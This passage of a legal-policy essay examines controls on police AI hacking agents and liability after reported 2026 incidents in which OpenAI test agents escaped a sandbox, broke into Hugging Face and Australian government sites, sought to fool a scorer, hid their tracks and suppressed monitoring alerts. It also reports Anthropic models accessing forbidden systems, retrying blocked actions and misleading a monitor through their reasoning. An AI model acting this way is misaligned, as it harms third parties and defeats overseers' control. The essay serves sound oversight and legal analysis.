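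Software can enforce this separation better than an agent's judgment of what is harmless. In one set of replays, Anthropic added a notice to the real company's system stating that access was not permitted, and the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company fell from about 69% to 23%. In nearly all of the remaining cases, the model only read things, such as public pages or user data. But reading user data despite the notice is still access, even if it damages nothing.

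It can be hard to decide which permission a command needs. A malformed request meant to make a server leak its address is a probe, but it might also crash the server. Guessing a password looks like testing from outside, but a correct guess gets the agent in. The safest rule is to classify each command by the most serious thing it could do. That rule will sometimes delay harmless commands, and officers will have to approve more steps by hand. This is manageable for one important server, but for several hundred machines, officers would have to approve a type of command in advance for all machines that pass the same checks.

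### What the agent should do when in doubt

A location check can show that a machine is domestic or abroad, or it can be inconclusive. Officers need to decide beforehand what the agent does when the check is inconclusive, because otherwise the agent will decide for itself.

Anthropic's tests suggest that an agent with a task to finish will interpret doubtful evidence in the way that lets it continue. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the PyPI incident, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated them as signs of the real internet only about 1% of the time. A separate program, or at least a separate model that sees only the evidence, should therefore decide whether there is doubt.

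If the agent can't tell where an ordinary infected machine is, it should stay out by default. Officers can look at the machine later, and its owner is no worse off than before. But the same default would make a warrant for a concealed server useless, since doubt about the server's location is the reason for the warrant. For a concealed server, the agent should by default take only the step that reveals the address. This stays within the argument that international custom permits police to find out whose consent they need.

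The main objection is that criminals can exploit the agent's caution. A gang that knows police agents avoid machines whose location is in doubt can route all its traffic through foreign relays or set false clocks and languages. Police would lose some cases that way, but they can still send such a machine's details to a person, who may have evidence the agent lacks.

### Stop rules that work

A stop rule is a condition, fixed in advance, on which the agent must halt and hand over to a person. For a police agent the conditions should include at least these:

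- The machine turns out to be abroad, or the agent can no longer tell where it is.
- The next step would need a machine or an act that is not in the scope.
- The machine appears to belong to a hospital, a government or some other owner whom the officers did not expect.
- The target disappears or responds in a way that the tests did not predict.
- The agent loses contact with the officer in charge.

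Some of these conditions deliberately repeat limits that the gateway already enforces, in case the gateway fails. The White House memorandum requires contractors to stop and report when they exceed their approval, and conditions like these would let software do the stopping.

A program outside the agent should check the conditions before every step and cut the connection when one is met. Writing the conditions into the prompt is not enough, because an agent may take hundreds of steps after reading them. Anthropic inserted a reminder into replays of the PyPI incident, telling Mythos 5 that only systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder was three steps old.

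The agent also needs a way to give up. The research model began looking for other targets after its own had shut down. Anthropic replayed that moment with one change, telling the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four steps every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no working exit. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an unrelated organisation's machine.

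AI companies are starting to adopt this principle. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, which is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). This rule is useful for a police agent because failing a search is lawful, but searching the wrong computer may not be.

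Commercial pressure works against building legal limits into agents. Anthropic built training exercises that make a task impossible and reward a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving them out a mistake. A police force that buys an agent because it rarely gives up may get one that doesn't accept failure when it should.

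Stopping can also cause harm, since an agent that halts halfway through removing malware may leave a computer that no longer starts properly. Each modification should have a safe stopping point, and the agent should be able to undo its changes before it leaves. The operator should treat those closing steps as part of the scope, so that halting does not justify further work on the machine.

### A record that the agent cannot alter

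Officers, judges and foreign governments will need to know afterwards what the agent did. A log that the agent writes and stores itself is weak evidence, because the agent could leave things out or make mistakes. The gateway should write the log and send a copy to a computer that neither the agent nor the investigating officers control.

To make later changes to the log visible, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Altering one entry then breaks the match with all those that follow. If the court receives the latest fingerprint every hour, the police cannot rewrite the earlier part of the log without detection.

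The log should keep the agent's commands and their results separate from its explanations. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the PyPI incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. An agent's account of why it entered a machine could mislead a judge in the same way. The explanations may still be worth keeping, since they can show that the agent had noticed a warning sign. The Claude models had not tried to hide what they did, so investigators could reconstruct the incidents in detail.

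A full log is also dangerous to keep because it could contain victims' private files and a list of vulnerable computers with instructions for getting into them. It is safer to store cryptographic hashes of the files instead of the files themselves, and to encrypt the rest of the log. The log records only what the gateway can observe, so it may miss anything a program does on its own inside a target machine.

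### A named person who can halt it

Somebody has to be able to stop the agent, and the scope should name that person. This helps to satisfy the American requirement that an officer be "present and acting" during a search. It also prevents the contractor, the developer and the police from each assuming that another is watching.

The officer should be able to stop the agent through controls outside it, such as cutting its network connection and cancelling its passwords, because these work whatever the agent does. The agent may misread a typed "stop". It should also halt by itself if the officer does not confirm at set intervals that someone is still supervising it.

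Human supervision is expensive. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the longest took more than 2,000 actions, so one person could not have watched throughout. Officers would have to work in shifts, and a person who approves hundreds of steps a day may stop reading them.

A second AI model can reduce the load by checking each action and passing only the suspicious ones to a person. Anthropic tested this on its incidents with a filter from its coding product, Claude Code. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. When the filter blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried a similar action in another way. The filter should therefore alert the officer after a few blocked attempts, as Claude Code does after three in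 a row.

Halting an agent does not undo what it has already released. Mythos 5's package was online for less than an hour, but cutting off the model during that time would not have stopped the package from running on machines that had downloaded it. Any code a police agent sends out should therefore expire on its own, and the agent should be unable to publish anything that strangers might install.

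### Agents that refuse unlawful acts

The police themselves operate the controls described so far, so an officer who wants to search an extra computer can add it to the scope. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a limit that would apply to the operator too. They argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them.

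*Law-Following AI* bases part of its case on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent analysis of the proposal, summarises the argument. The law lets people act through others on the assumption that a human employee who breaks the law on an employer's orders remains accountable for it. Otherwise an employer could benefit from crimes while someone else bore the consequences. An AI agent that obeys every order removes that check, so AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve the person they work for.

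The argument is particularly strong for governments. A police chief who wants an unlawful search has to find officers willing to do it, and some will refuse or report it. An obedient agent would do it without objection, and one officer could run many copies. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) concludes that a government should verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them public power.

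This proposal is hard to apply to a hidden computer because the law is often unclear. If the server is in Romania, the search may be lawful under a US warrant, a crime under Romanian law, and a breach of sovereignty in the view of some governments but not others. An agent that obeyed every country's law would have to refuse almost any search of a machine that might be abroad, while one that obeyed only US law would do nothing to protect other countries. Specialists disagree about these questions, and it is unrealistic to expect an agent to settle them in the seconds before it connects.

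Domestic law poses difficulties too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which do not transfer easily to AI systems. It also notes that an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when software does it at superhuman speed or on a very large scale. An agent could therefore obey every rule written for human investigators and still do something legislators would have banned if they had foreseen it.

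An agent would not have to decide unsettled legal questions. A human officer who discovers that a server is in Romania is expected to stop and call a prosecutor, not to rule on Romanian law. Like the officer, an agent could be required to refuse plainly unlawful acts and refer uncertain ones to a prosecutor. It would refuse an order to enter a computer that no warrant covers, and it would refer the case if a server turned out to be abroad.

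Anthropic's questions to Opus 4.7 offer some support for this reply. When researchers paused the run and asked the model whether it was authorized to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it was not permitted. A model can apparently notice that a specific permission is missing more easily than it can judge in general whether it is acting lawfully. A police agent could be required to name the scope entry that covers each machine before connecting to it, and the gateway could check that the entry exists.

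This reply makes the proposal more modest. In the hard cases, the agent follows its scope and asks for help, which an agent without legal training could also do. Law-following adds a refusal when the scope is plainly wrong, for example because an officer has listed a journalist's laptop under a warrant for a criminal's server. Such refusals would not be fully reliable, since models can reason their way around a rule. An agent might also refuse a lawful search that a judge had approved, but that error is easier to accept because officers can still do the search themselves.

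### Tying the agent to its authority

An agent that refuses to act without authority must be able to tell whether the authority is genuine, because anyone can type that a judge has approved a search. One solution is for the court to sign the scope digitally, so that the gateway rejects any version the court has not signed. An officer could then not add a machine to the scope without the court's approval.

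Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose something similar for all AI agents. They point out that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether somebody validly granted its authority. Under their proposal, an independent registry would list each agent and tie it to one or more identified people or organisations. A digital legal document attached to the agent would set out what it may do, and software would check each act against that document and the law in force at the time. Whoever controls the agent's authority could also revoke it, which the paper calls a legal kill switch.

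If a police agent were registered, a foreign government that found it on one of its computers could quickly learn which force was responsible. The agent's authority could also end automatically when the warrant expired.

Secrecy is a problem, since a gang that could look up police agents would learn that it was under investigation. A court could seal the entry and disclose it only to another government that reports an intrusion. Another problem is that criminals will not register their own agents, and the paper lists participants outside the framework among its limits. It treats testing the design in practice as an open question.

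The registry's software is supposed to apply the legislation and court decisions relevant to each act, but it cannot select the right country's law when the computer's location is concealed. Although registration can establish who sent the agent and on what authority, the agent would still need a way to check the computer's location and a rule for what to do when the location is uncertain.

### Safeguards for government operations

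The builders of an agent cannot decide whether a government should use it, or what happens to officials who misuse it. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* (August 2026) addresses those questions for the White House's program of hacking by private companies. It proposes eight safeguards that should be in place if the program allows AI agents:

1. The government tests the AI system in realistic simulated networks, known as cyber ranges.
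2. Senior officials certify that the system is fit for use, and political leaders certify that its use is appropriate. Congressional committees receive each decision with the reasons for it.
3. Monitoring runs in real time during testing and use.
4. Operators can intervene in the system, constrain it or shut it down, and have training in how to do so.
5. Detailed logs resist tampering.
6. AI operations have a narrower set of permitted targets, chosen so that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.
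7. Companies face stronger penalties for breach of contract, negligence or recklessness.
8. Stricter reporting rules apply when an operation exceeds its limits. Congress receives the information and the public learns as much as possible.

Monitoring, shutdown and logging are largely the controls described above. The certification requirement would also make named officials answerable for the decision to use an agent at all, which software cannot do. The narrower set of targets would matter most for concealed servers. Officials can hardly conclude that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks if they don't know which country they might offend, so this safeguard could rule out most such servers or limit the agent to finding the address.

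Testing is the least certain of the eight. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the behaviour in its incidents. When it recreated the incidents in simulations, its newest models took severely harmful actions only when their output correctly stated that the environment was simulated. A police agent might therefore behave worse in a cyber range than on a real network, or better because it recognises a test. Officials should use the results to find faults, not to give a judge a failure rate.

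Under the reporting rules, Congress would learn that an agent had gone beyond its limits, but the proposal does not mention telling the country whose computer the agent entered.

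## Who is liable when no person decided on the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI's staff did not realise that their own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. Hacking laws mostly punish people for break-ins they intended, so it is doubtful that anyone committed a crime. A victim may do better in the civil courts.

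### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but could install software packages through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet.

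According to OpenAI's later technical report, between July 10 and 13 agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the open internet and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

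Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received a task that, by mistake, was impossible. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, so the counts are estimates.

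OpenAI had several warnings. By May 26, agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet through Artifactory, and one internal team noticed some of this activity. On June 27, an alert led staff to agents using Artifactory to move around the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. Staff took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board.

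### The government websites

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its other tests and found that its agents had entered Australian government websites in June. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that one was a Medicare data portal that held private information, but that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. The others belonged to a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that its models had no authorization.

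These agents had apparently begun with simple tasks involving public data. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) reports that they then created private accounts and temporary email addresses that hid their activity. Asymmetric Security, which investigated the incident, could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate.

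The American incidents were milder. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that OpenAI's agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The agencies told NPR that the agents had exposed no private data (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*). The AI research group Transluce looked for traces of agents in two public web services. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues describe failed hacking attempts on an Education Department site and on Library and Archives Canada, and more aggressive probing of many other sites. They found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information.

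These incidents would not all count as hacking even if a person had carried them out. Copying public SEC data is probably not access "without authorization" on the reasoning in *hiQ*, even if it breaks the site's rules. A failed attack can be a crime, but only if somebody intended it to succeed. The Medicare portal is the clearest case of hacking because the agents got past its protections.

### What the CFAA requires a person to intend

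The CFAA has different mental elements for its different offences:

| Offence | What the person must intend or know | What else must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information, section 1030(a)(2) | Intends to access a computer without authorization | The person obtains information |
| Sending harmful code, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends a program or command, and intends damage | The code causes damage without authorization |
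| Reckless damage, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intends to access a computer without authorization | The person recklessly causes damage |
| Damage and loss, section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intends to access a computer without authorization | The access causes damage and loss, even without recklessness |

The operator is the most likely defendant because it sets the agent to work. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the operator and the developer. It intended its agents to break into mock targets, which it was entitled to attack. Nothing in either investigation suggests that an employee intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

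*AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish 2026), argues that a case for reckless damage is plausible. A company could be disregarding a known risk if it gives a model the job of exploiting software, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside. Facts that emerged after the alert strengthen that case, since OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had seized control of Artifactory. In its defence, OpenAI can say that it had blocked the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents escaped through a new one.

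But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The offence also requires that the person *intentionally* accessed the computer without authorization, and someone who is careless about where an agent might go does not thereby intend to access the computers it reaches. A prosecutor would have to argue that launching agents built to break into computers was itself the intentional access, whichever computers they ended up in. That argument stretches the wording a long way, and the rule of lenity counts against it.

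A developer that only supplies a model to somebody else is less directly involved in the offence, because it does not start the agent or choose its task. It would be an accomplice only if it meant to help with a crime. Its legal position changes if its staff steer the running agent.

The user of an agent may count as the person who accesses a computer, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Amazon v. Perplexity* for an agent that worked through the user's browser. That does not settle whether the user intended unauthorized access. A user who asks for a table of Medicare statistics does not intend the agent to break into the portal, but one who tells it to get the table "whatever it takes" after it reports reaching a login page is in a much worse legal position.

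Liability depends a great deal on when a person learns of the break-in. An operator who reads in the log that the agent is inside a stranger's server and lets it continue has chosen the access. According to OpenAI, its staff began stopping the tests shortly after they looked into an alert on July 19, and connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20. If that is right, the agents' work inside Hugging Face was over before anyone who could have stopped it knew about it.

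### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak security was on the early internet, and he designed the program, now known as the Morris worm, to use little of each computer's capacity. He programmed it to install another copy one time in seven on computers that reported already having one, in case administrators had faked the report. This rate was far too high, and the worm spread quickly and crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris tried to send out instructions for killing it, but the network was too clogged for them to arrive in time.

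In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York upheld Morris's conviction under an earlier version of the CFAA. The court held that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, and rejected his argument that it also had to prove he intended the damage. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

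Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* because the worm did its damage without further direction from its creator. The case is a good precedent against the argument that people aren't liable for what software does on its own after they release it. But Morris had written the worm to enter computers where he had no account, including by guessing passwords. He misjudged what would happen once it was there, whereas OpenAI's staff misjudged whether their agents could get to other people's computers at all. *Morris* is of little help to a prosecutor on that point.

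The other case they cite, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limit. A federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a customer's car, but Porsche meant to send the update to that car.

*Morris* would fit an operator who tells an agent to spread to any machine it can enter and hopes it will do no harm. It would also fit someone who sends an agent into a rival's server to copy a price list, if the agent then deletes a database. In both cases the operator chose the break-in and is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent's later steps.

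### Whether anyone will face charges

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". The offence does not require malice, but prosecutors rarely pursue a company over an accident when the main victim is working with it on repairs.

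Since 2022, the Justice Department has also instructed prosecutors to charge access without authorization only if the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. An employee who did not know that the agents had left the sandbox could not have known those facts. An AI agent is not an employee, and a company's guilt normally depends on an employee's act and state of mind.

A prosecutor might try to get round this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. The Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

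The decision on June 27 to let the test run is the best evidence of wilful blindness. Staff knew by then that agents were using Artifactory in ways nobody had intended. But the activity they had found was inside OpenAI's own network, and there is no sign that they avoided learning more. They investigated the alert, and a week later they investigated the next one and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. The decision looks like poor judgement, perhaps serious enough for a negligence claim. Wilful blindness also substitutes for knowledge, whereas the CFAA requires an intention to access the computer.

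The argument would be much stronger against a company that had the same experience today. After the summer of 2026, nobody who tests hacking agents can plausibly claim not to know that the agents may get out. An operator that turned off its network logs before such a test to avoid having anything to report would come close to the *Global-Tech* description.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, makes some prosecutions more likely. It directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues think that the order and the summer's incidents create risks for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards. The order's wording best fits a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to break in. A president cannot change the elements of an offence by order,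 so a case that lacks the required intent will still fail.

They advise recording each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it. A careful record can be used to rebut a charge of recklessness, but it can also be used to prove that someone foresaw the break-in.

### What a victim can claim

The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation, usually if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in counts, so Hugging Face would probably pass that threshold. However, the claim still requires a violation, so the question of intent remains. The civil provision also rules out claims for the negligent design of software, which would be an obstacle for a victim who argues that a developer trained its model badly.

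An ordinary negligence claim does not require proof of intent. The victim has to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused its loss. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which would help a claimant. The company's best defence is that it ran an isolated environment, fixed what it found and fell victim to a flaw that nobody knew about.

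OpenAI has also argued in public that every major AI lab faces the same challenge, but that would be a weak defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs had them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new precaution.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Many US courts do not allow a negligence claim between strangers for purely financial loss, and judges disagree about whether altered or copied data counts as property damage. This might block a claim by a company that had spent $200,000 on security consultants, but it would not block one by a hospital whose patients were harmed because an agent shut down its computers.

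### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its models and created a "public nuisance" by developing dangerous ones without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from them. He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and counted it among "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

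The suit does not depend on anyone having intended the break-in. The deception claim concerns what OpenAI told the public, and the nuisance claim concerns how it ran its business. Bonta also has evidence from after July. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

Public nuisance is an old doctrine for harms such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and courts have disagreed about extending it to other kinds of harm. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld its use against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker. The California precedent helps Bonta, but he will probably have to prove what OpenAI knew and when. He will also have to show a threat to the public at large, although the known victims are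 a few organisations.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over an industry-wide challenge, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026. California gives a defendant 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. The remedies Boone describes do not include compensation for Hugging Face.

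Other states are still investigating. Alabama has issued a subpoena, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Liability without fault

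Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. One option is strict liability, under which the person responsible for an activity pays for the harm it causes even after taking every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply it to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

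The events of July illustrate the case for applying strict liability to hacking agents. If the repairs of July 5 and 6 were reasonable, Hugging Face might lose a negligence claim, even though it did nothing to invite the attack and OpenAI chose to run the test. The operator also holds the evidence about who was careless. And the operator can decide not to run the test, or buy insurance for it, which a stranger on the internet cannot do.

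The main objection to strict liability is that victims often learn about these incidents only because the company looks for them and discloses them. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the break-ins on their own. A company that must pay for every intrusion it uncovers has a reason to stop looking. Wijk and colleagues raised a related worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Legislators could reduce this problem by combining strict liability with a duty to report and a heavier penalty for concealment, but somebody would still have to detect the concealment.

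Deciding which agents the rule should cover is also difficult. Courts hesitate to apply strict liability to common activities, and people use AI agents for ordinary tasks such as booking flights. A rule limited to agents that run with their safeguards against hacking turned off would cover the Hugging Face test, but it might miss the Australian incidents, where the agents seem to have started with harmless requests for data.

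Congress could instead treat an agent's access as the operator's own act. That goes too far for criminal law, since it could make a user a criminal because their shopping assistant guessed a password. The rule is easier to defend as a basis for civil penalties, particularly against companies that run many agents.

A legal duty to keep a means of shutting agents down would have limited effect if operators could decide when to use it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on June 27 but decided that they did not need to. The duty would also have to specify when the operator must shut the agents down, as a stop rule does.

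Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Reporting would help victims find out what happened to them, but it would not by itself determine who is liable, and an operator can report only the intrusions it has detected.

### When the computer or the operator is in another country

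An agent that moves from one computer to another can bring its operator under the criminal law of a country the operator never considered. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to make unauthorized access a crime and to establish jurisdiction over offences committed on their territory, which is usually read to include attacks from abroad on computers there. Several countries may therefore claim jurisdiction over the same intrusion, and the CFAA may also apply.

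The mental element required for the offence differs between countries. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorized access to restricted data, but only if the person intends the access and knows that it is unauthorized. German law is stricter for a careless operator because it treats people as acting intentionally if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it. A German prosecutor could therefore ask whether OpenAI's staff had foreseen an escape and accepted it. The evidence probably would not show that, because they had tried to block the way out, but an operator that had accepted the possibility would be at risk.

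Under Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, a company must be answerable when its poor supervision lets a natural person acting under its authority commit a cybercrime for its benefit. The wording does not cover an AI agent that breaks in by itself, even though poor supervision is the fault the article addresses.

Extradition would fail for similar reasons. It usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so the United States is unlikely to hand over an engineer for access that nobody intended.

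Suppose the police unit's agent in the invented case finds a saved password on the control server and uses it to enter a stranger's computer. The officers intended to access only the server in their warrant, so a CFAA charge over the second computer would face the same obstacle as one against OpenAI. If the officer on duty sees the new machine in the log and lets the agent continue, the officer has chosen that access, and section 1030(f) does not exempt an unlawful search. If the machine is in Germany, the officer's state of mind could matter from the moment the agent started, because the unit knew the agent might end up abroad.

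Victims cannot pursue a legal claim they do not know they have, and an agent's traffic may appear to come from somewhere other than its source. OpenAI's agents routed requests through the Modal customer's container, short-lived tunnels and a screenshot service. Cable and colleagues found requests to government sites that had gone through a Portuguese web archive. An American or Canadian administrator who looked up the address would have seen the archive and had no reason to suspect a test in California.

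Often only the operator can put this right, and it may be slow to do so. OpenAI learned of the suspected Australian breaches in mid-August and did not notify Medicare until September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the notice was an email to a generic government inbox. OpenAI said it had waited so that it could give a full account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. If a national government had to wait that long, the owner of a home computer at an unknown address could easily never be told.

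American data breach laws generally require an organisation that holds personal data to tell the people affected when somebody steals it, but they do not require the operator of an AI agent to tell a computer's owner that the agent got in. If the agent got into an account on a commercial service, the operator can at least notify the company that runs the service, as OpenAI did. If it got into a machine behind a VPN or on a private network, the operator may have only an address that belongs to someone else.

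Even a victim who identifies the operator needs a court with power over it. A foreign victim of an American company can sue where the company is based, so Australia could bring a claim against OpenAI in California. It is harder for an American victim to sue a foreign operator in their home state, because they normally have to show that the operator directed its conduct at that state. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the defendant's own conduct must create this link and that an injury to someone who lives in the state is not enough.

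An operator whose agent picked the target could contest a court's jurisdiction by saying that it never aimed at anyone in that state or country. For claims under federal law such as the CFAA, an American court can count the operator's contacts with the United States as a whole, which helps a victim suing a company with American customers but hardly helps against one without them. A victim who wins against a foreign operator would probably have to ask a court in the operator's country to enforce the judgment, and the operator could argue there that the American court had no jurisdiction over it.

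## What people and states can do when a government's agent searches the wrong computer

Suing a police force is harder than suing a private operator, because people can sue a government only where the law lets them. But a defendant can also ask the criminal court to exclude the evidence, and a foreign state can complain to the government that sent the agent. All these remedies depend on somebody finding out about the search, and an AI agent makes several of them harder to use.

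### Excluding the evidence

US courts can exclude evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search. They do this to deter police misconduct, so they usually admit the evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved invalid. The Supreme Court created this good-faith exception in *United States v. Leon* (1984).

The good-faith exception decided the Playpen cases. All eleven federal appeals courts that considered the FBI's single warrant for the site's visitors let prosecutors use the evidence. Four held that the magistrate judge had exceeded her powers. Others did not decide the issue, including the Second Circuit, which assumed a violation for the sake of argument and applied the exception.

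In *United States v. Taylor* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit allowed evidence from searches made under a void warrant. A federal statute confines a magistrate judge's powers to her own district, and this warrant reached beyond it, so the warrant was void from the start and the searches violated the Fourth Amendment. But excluding evidence is meant to deter misconduct by officers, not judges, and the court decided that a reasonably well-trained officer would not have known the search was illegal.

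The defendants argued that the FBI had misled the judge. The front of the application placed the property in the Eastern District of Virginia, and the affidavit did not state until page 29 of 31 that the code would search computers "wherever located". The majority thought the officers had done their best with an unsuitable form. Judge Tjoflat (2019) disagreed in the companion case, *United States v. Steven Vincent Smith*, and would have excluded the evidence.

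A later Playpen defendant, Hart, pointed to a 2009 Justice Department manual that told officers to get several warrants if they expected a network search to retrieve data from several places. The Eleventh Circuit (2020) held that it had to follow *Taylor*, even though the judges in *Taylor* had not discussed the manual. The same could happen with AI agents, because the first defendant to challenge a search by one may know little about how the agent worked, and a loss could bind later defendants who have better evidence.

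### Good faith and the agent's own choices

If a judge signs a warrant that lets an agent pick its own targets, and a higher court later finds the warrant too vague, the officers can argue that they relied on the judge in good faith, provided they told the judge how much freedom the agent had. Under *Leon*, this good-faith exception does not protect officers whose application misled the judge through a deliberate or reckless falsehood.

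The government's good-faith argument will weaken as judges criticise warrants that don't limit which devices can be searched. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that the later stages of the search were unconstitutional because the warrant gave no criteria for choosing which phones to examine more closely. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 phones, and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. An agent that breaks into computers takes the data itself, so no company can refuse. Only one other justice joined Jackson's opinion, and it does not bind lower courts. It may not help Chatrie either. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects the good-faith exception to keep the evidence against him admissible.

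The situation is different when an agent enters a machine outside its warrant, because no judge made a decision about that machine. The Court in *Leon* assumed that officers had searched only places they could reasonably believe the warrant covered. Here, the officers would have to argue that they relied on their own tool, the agent.

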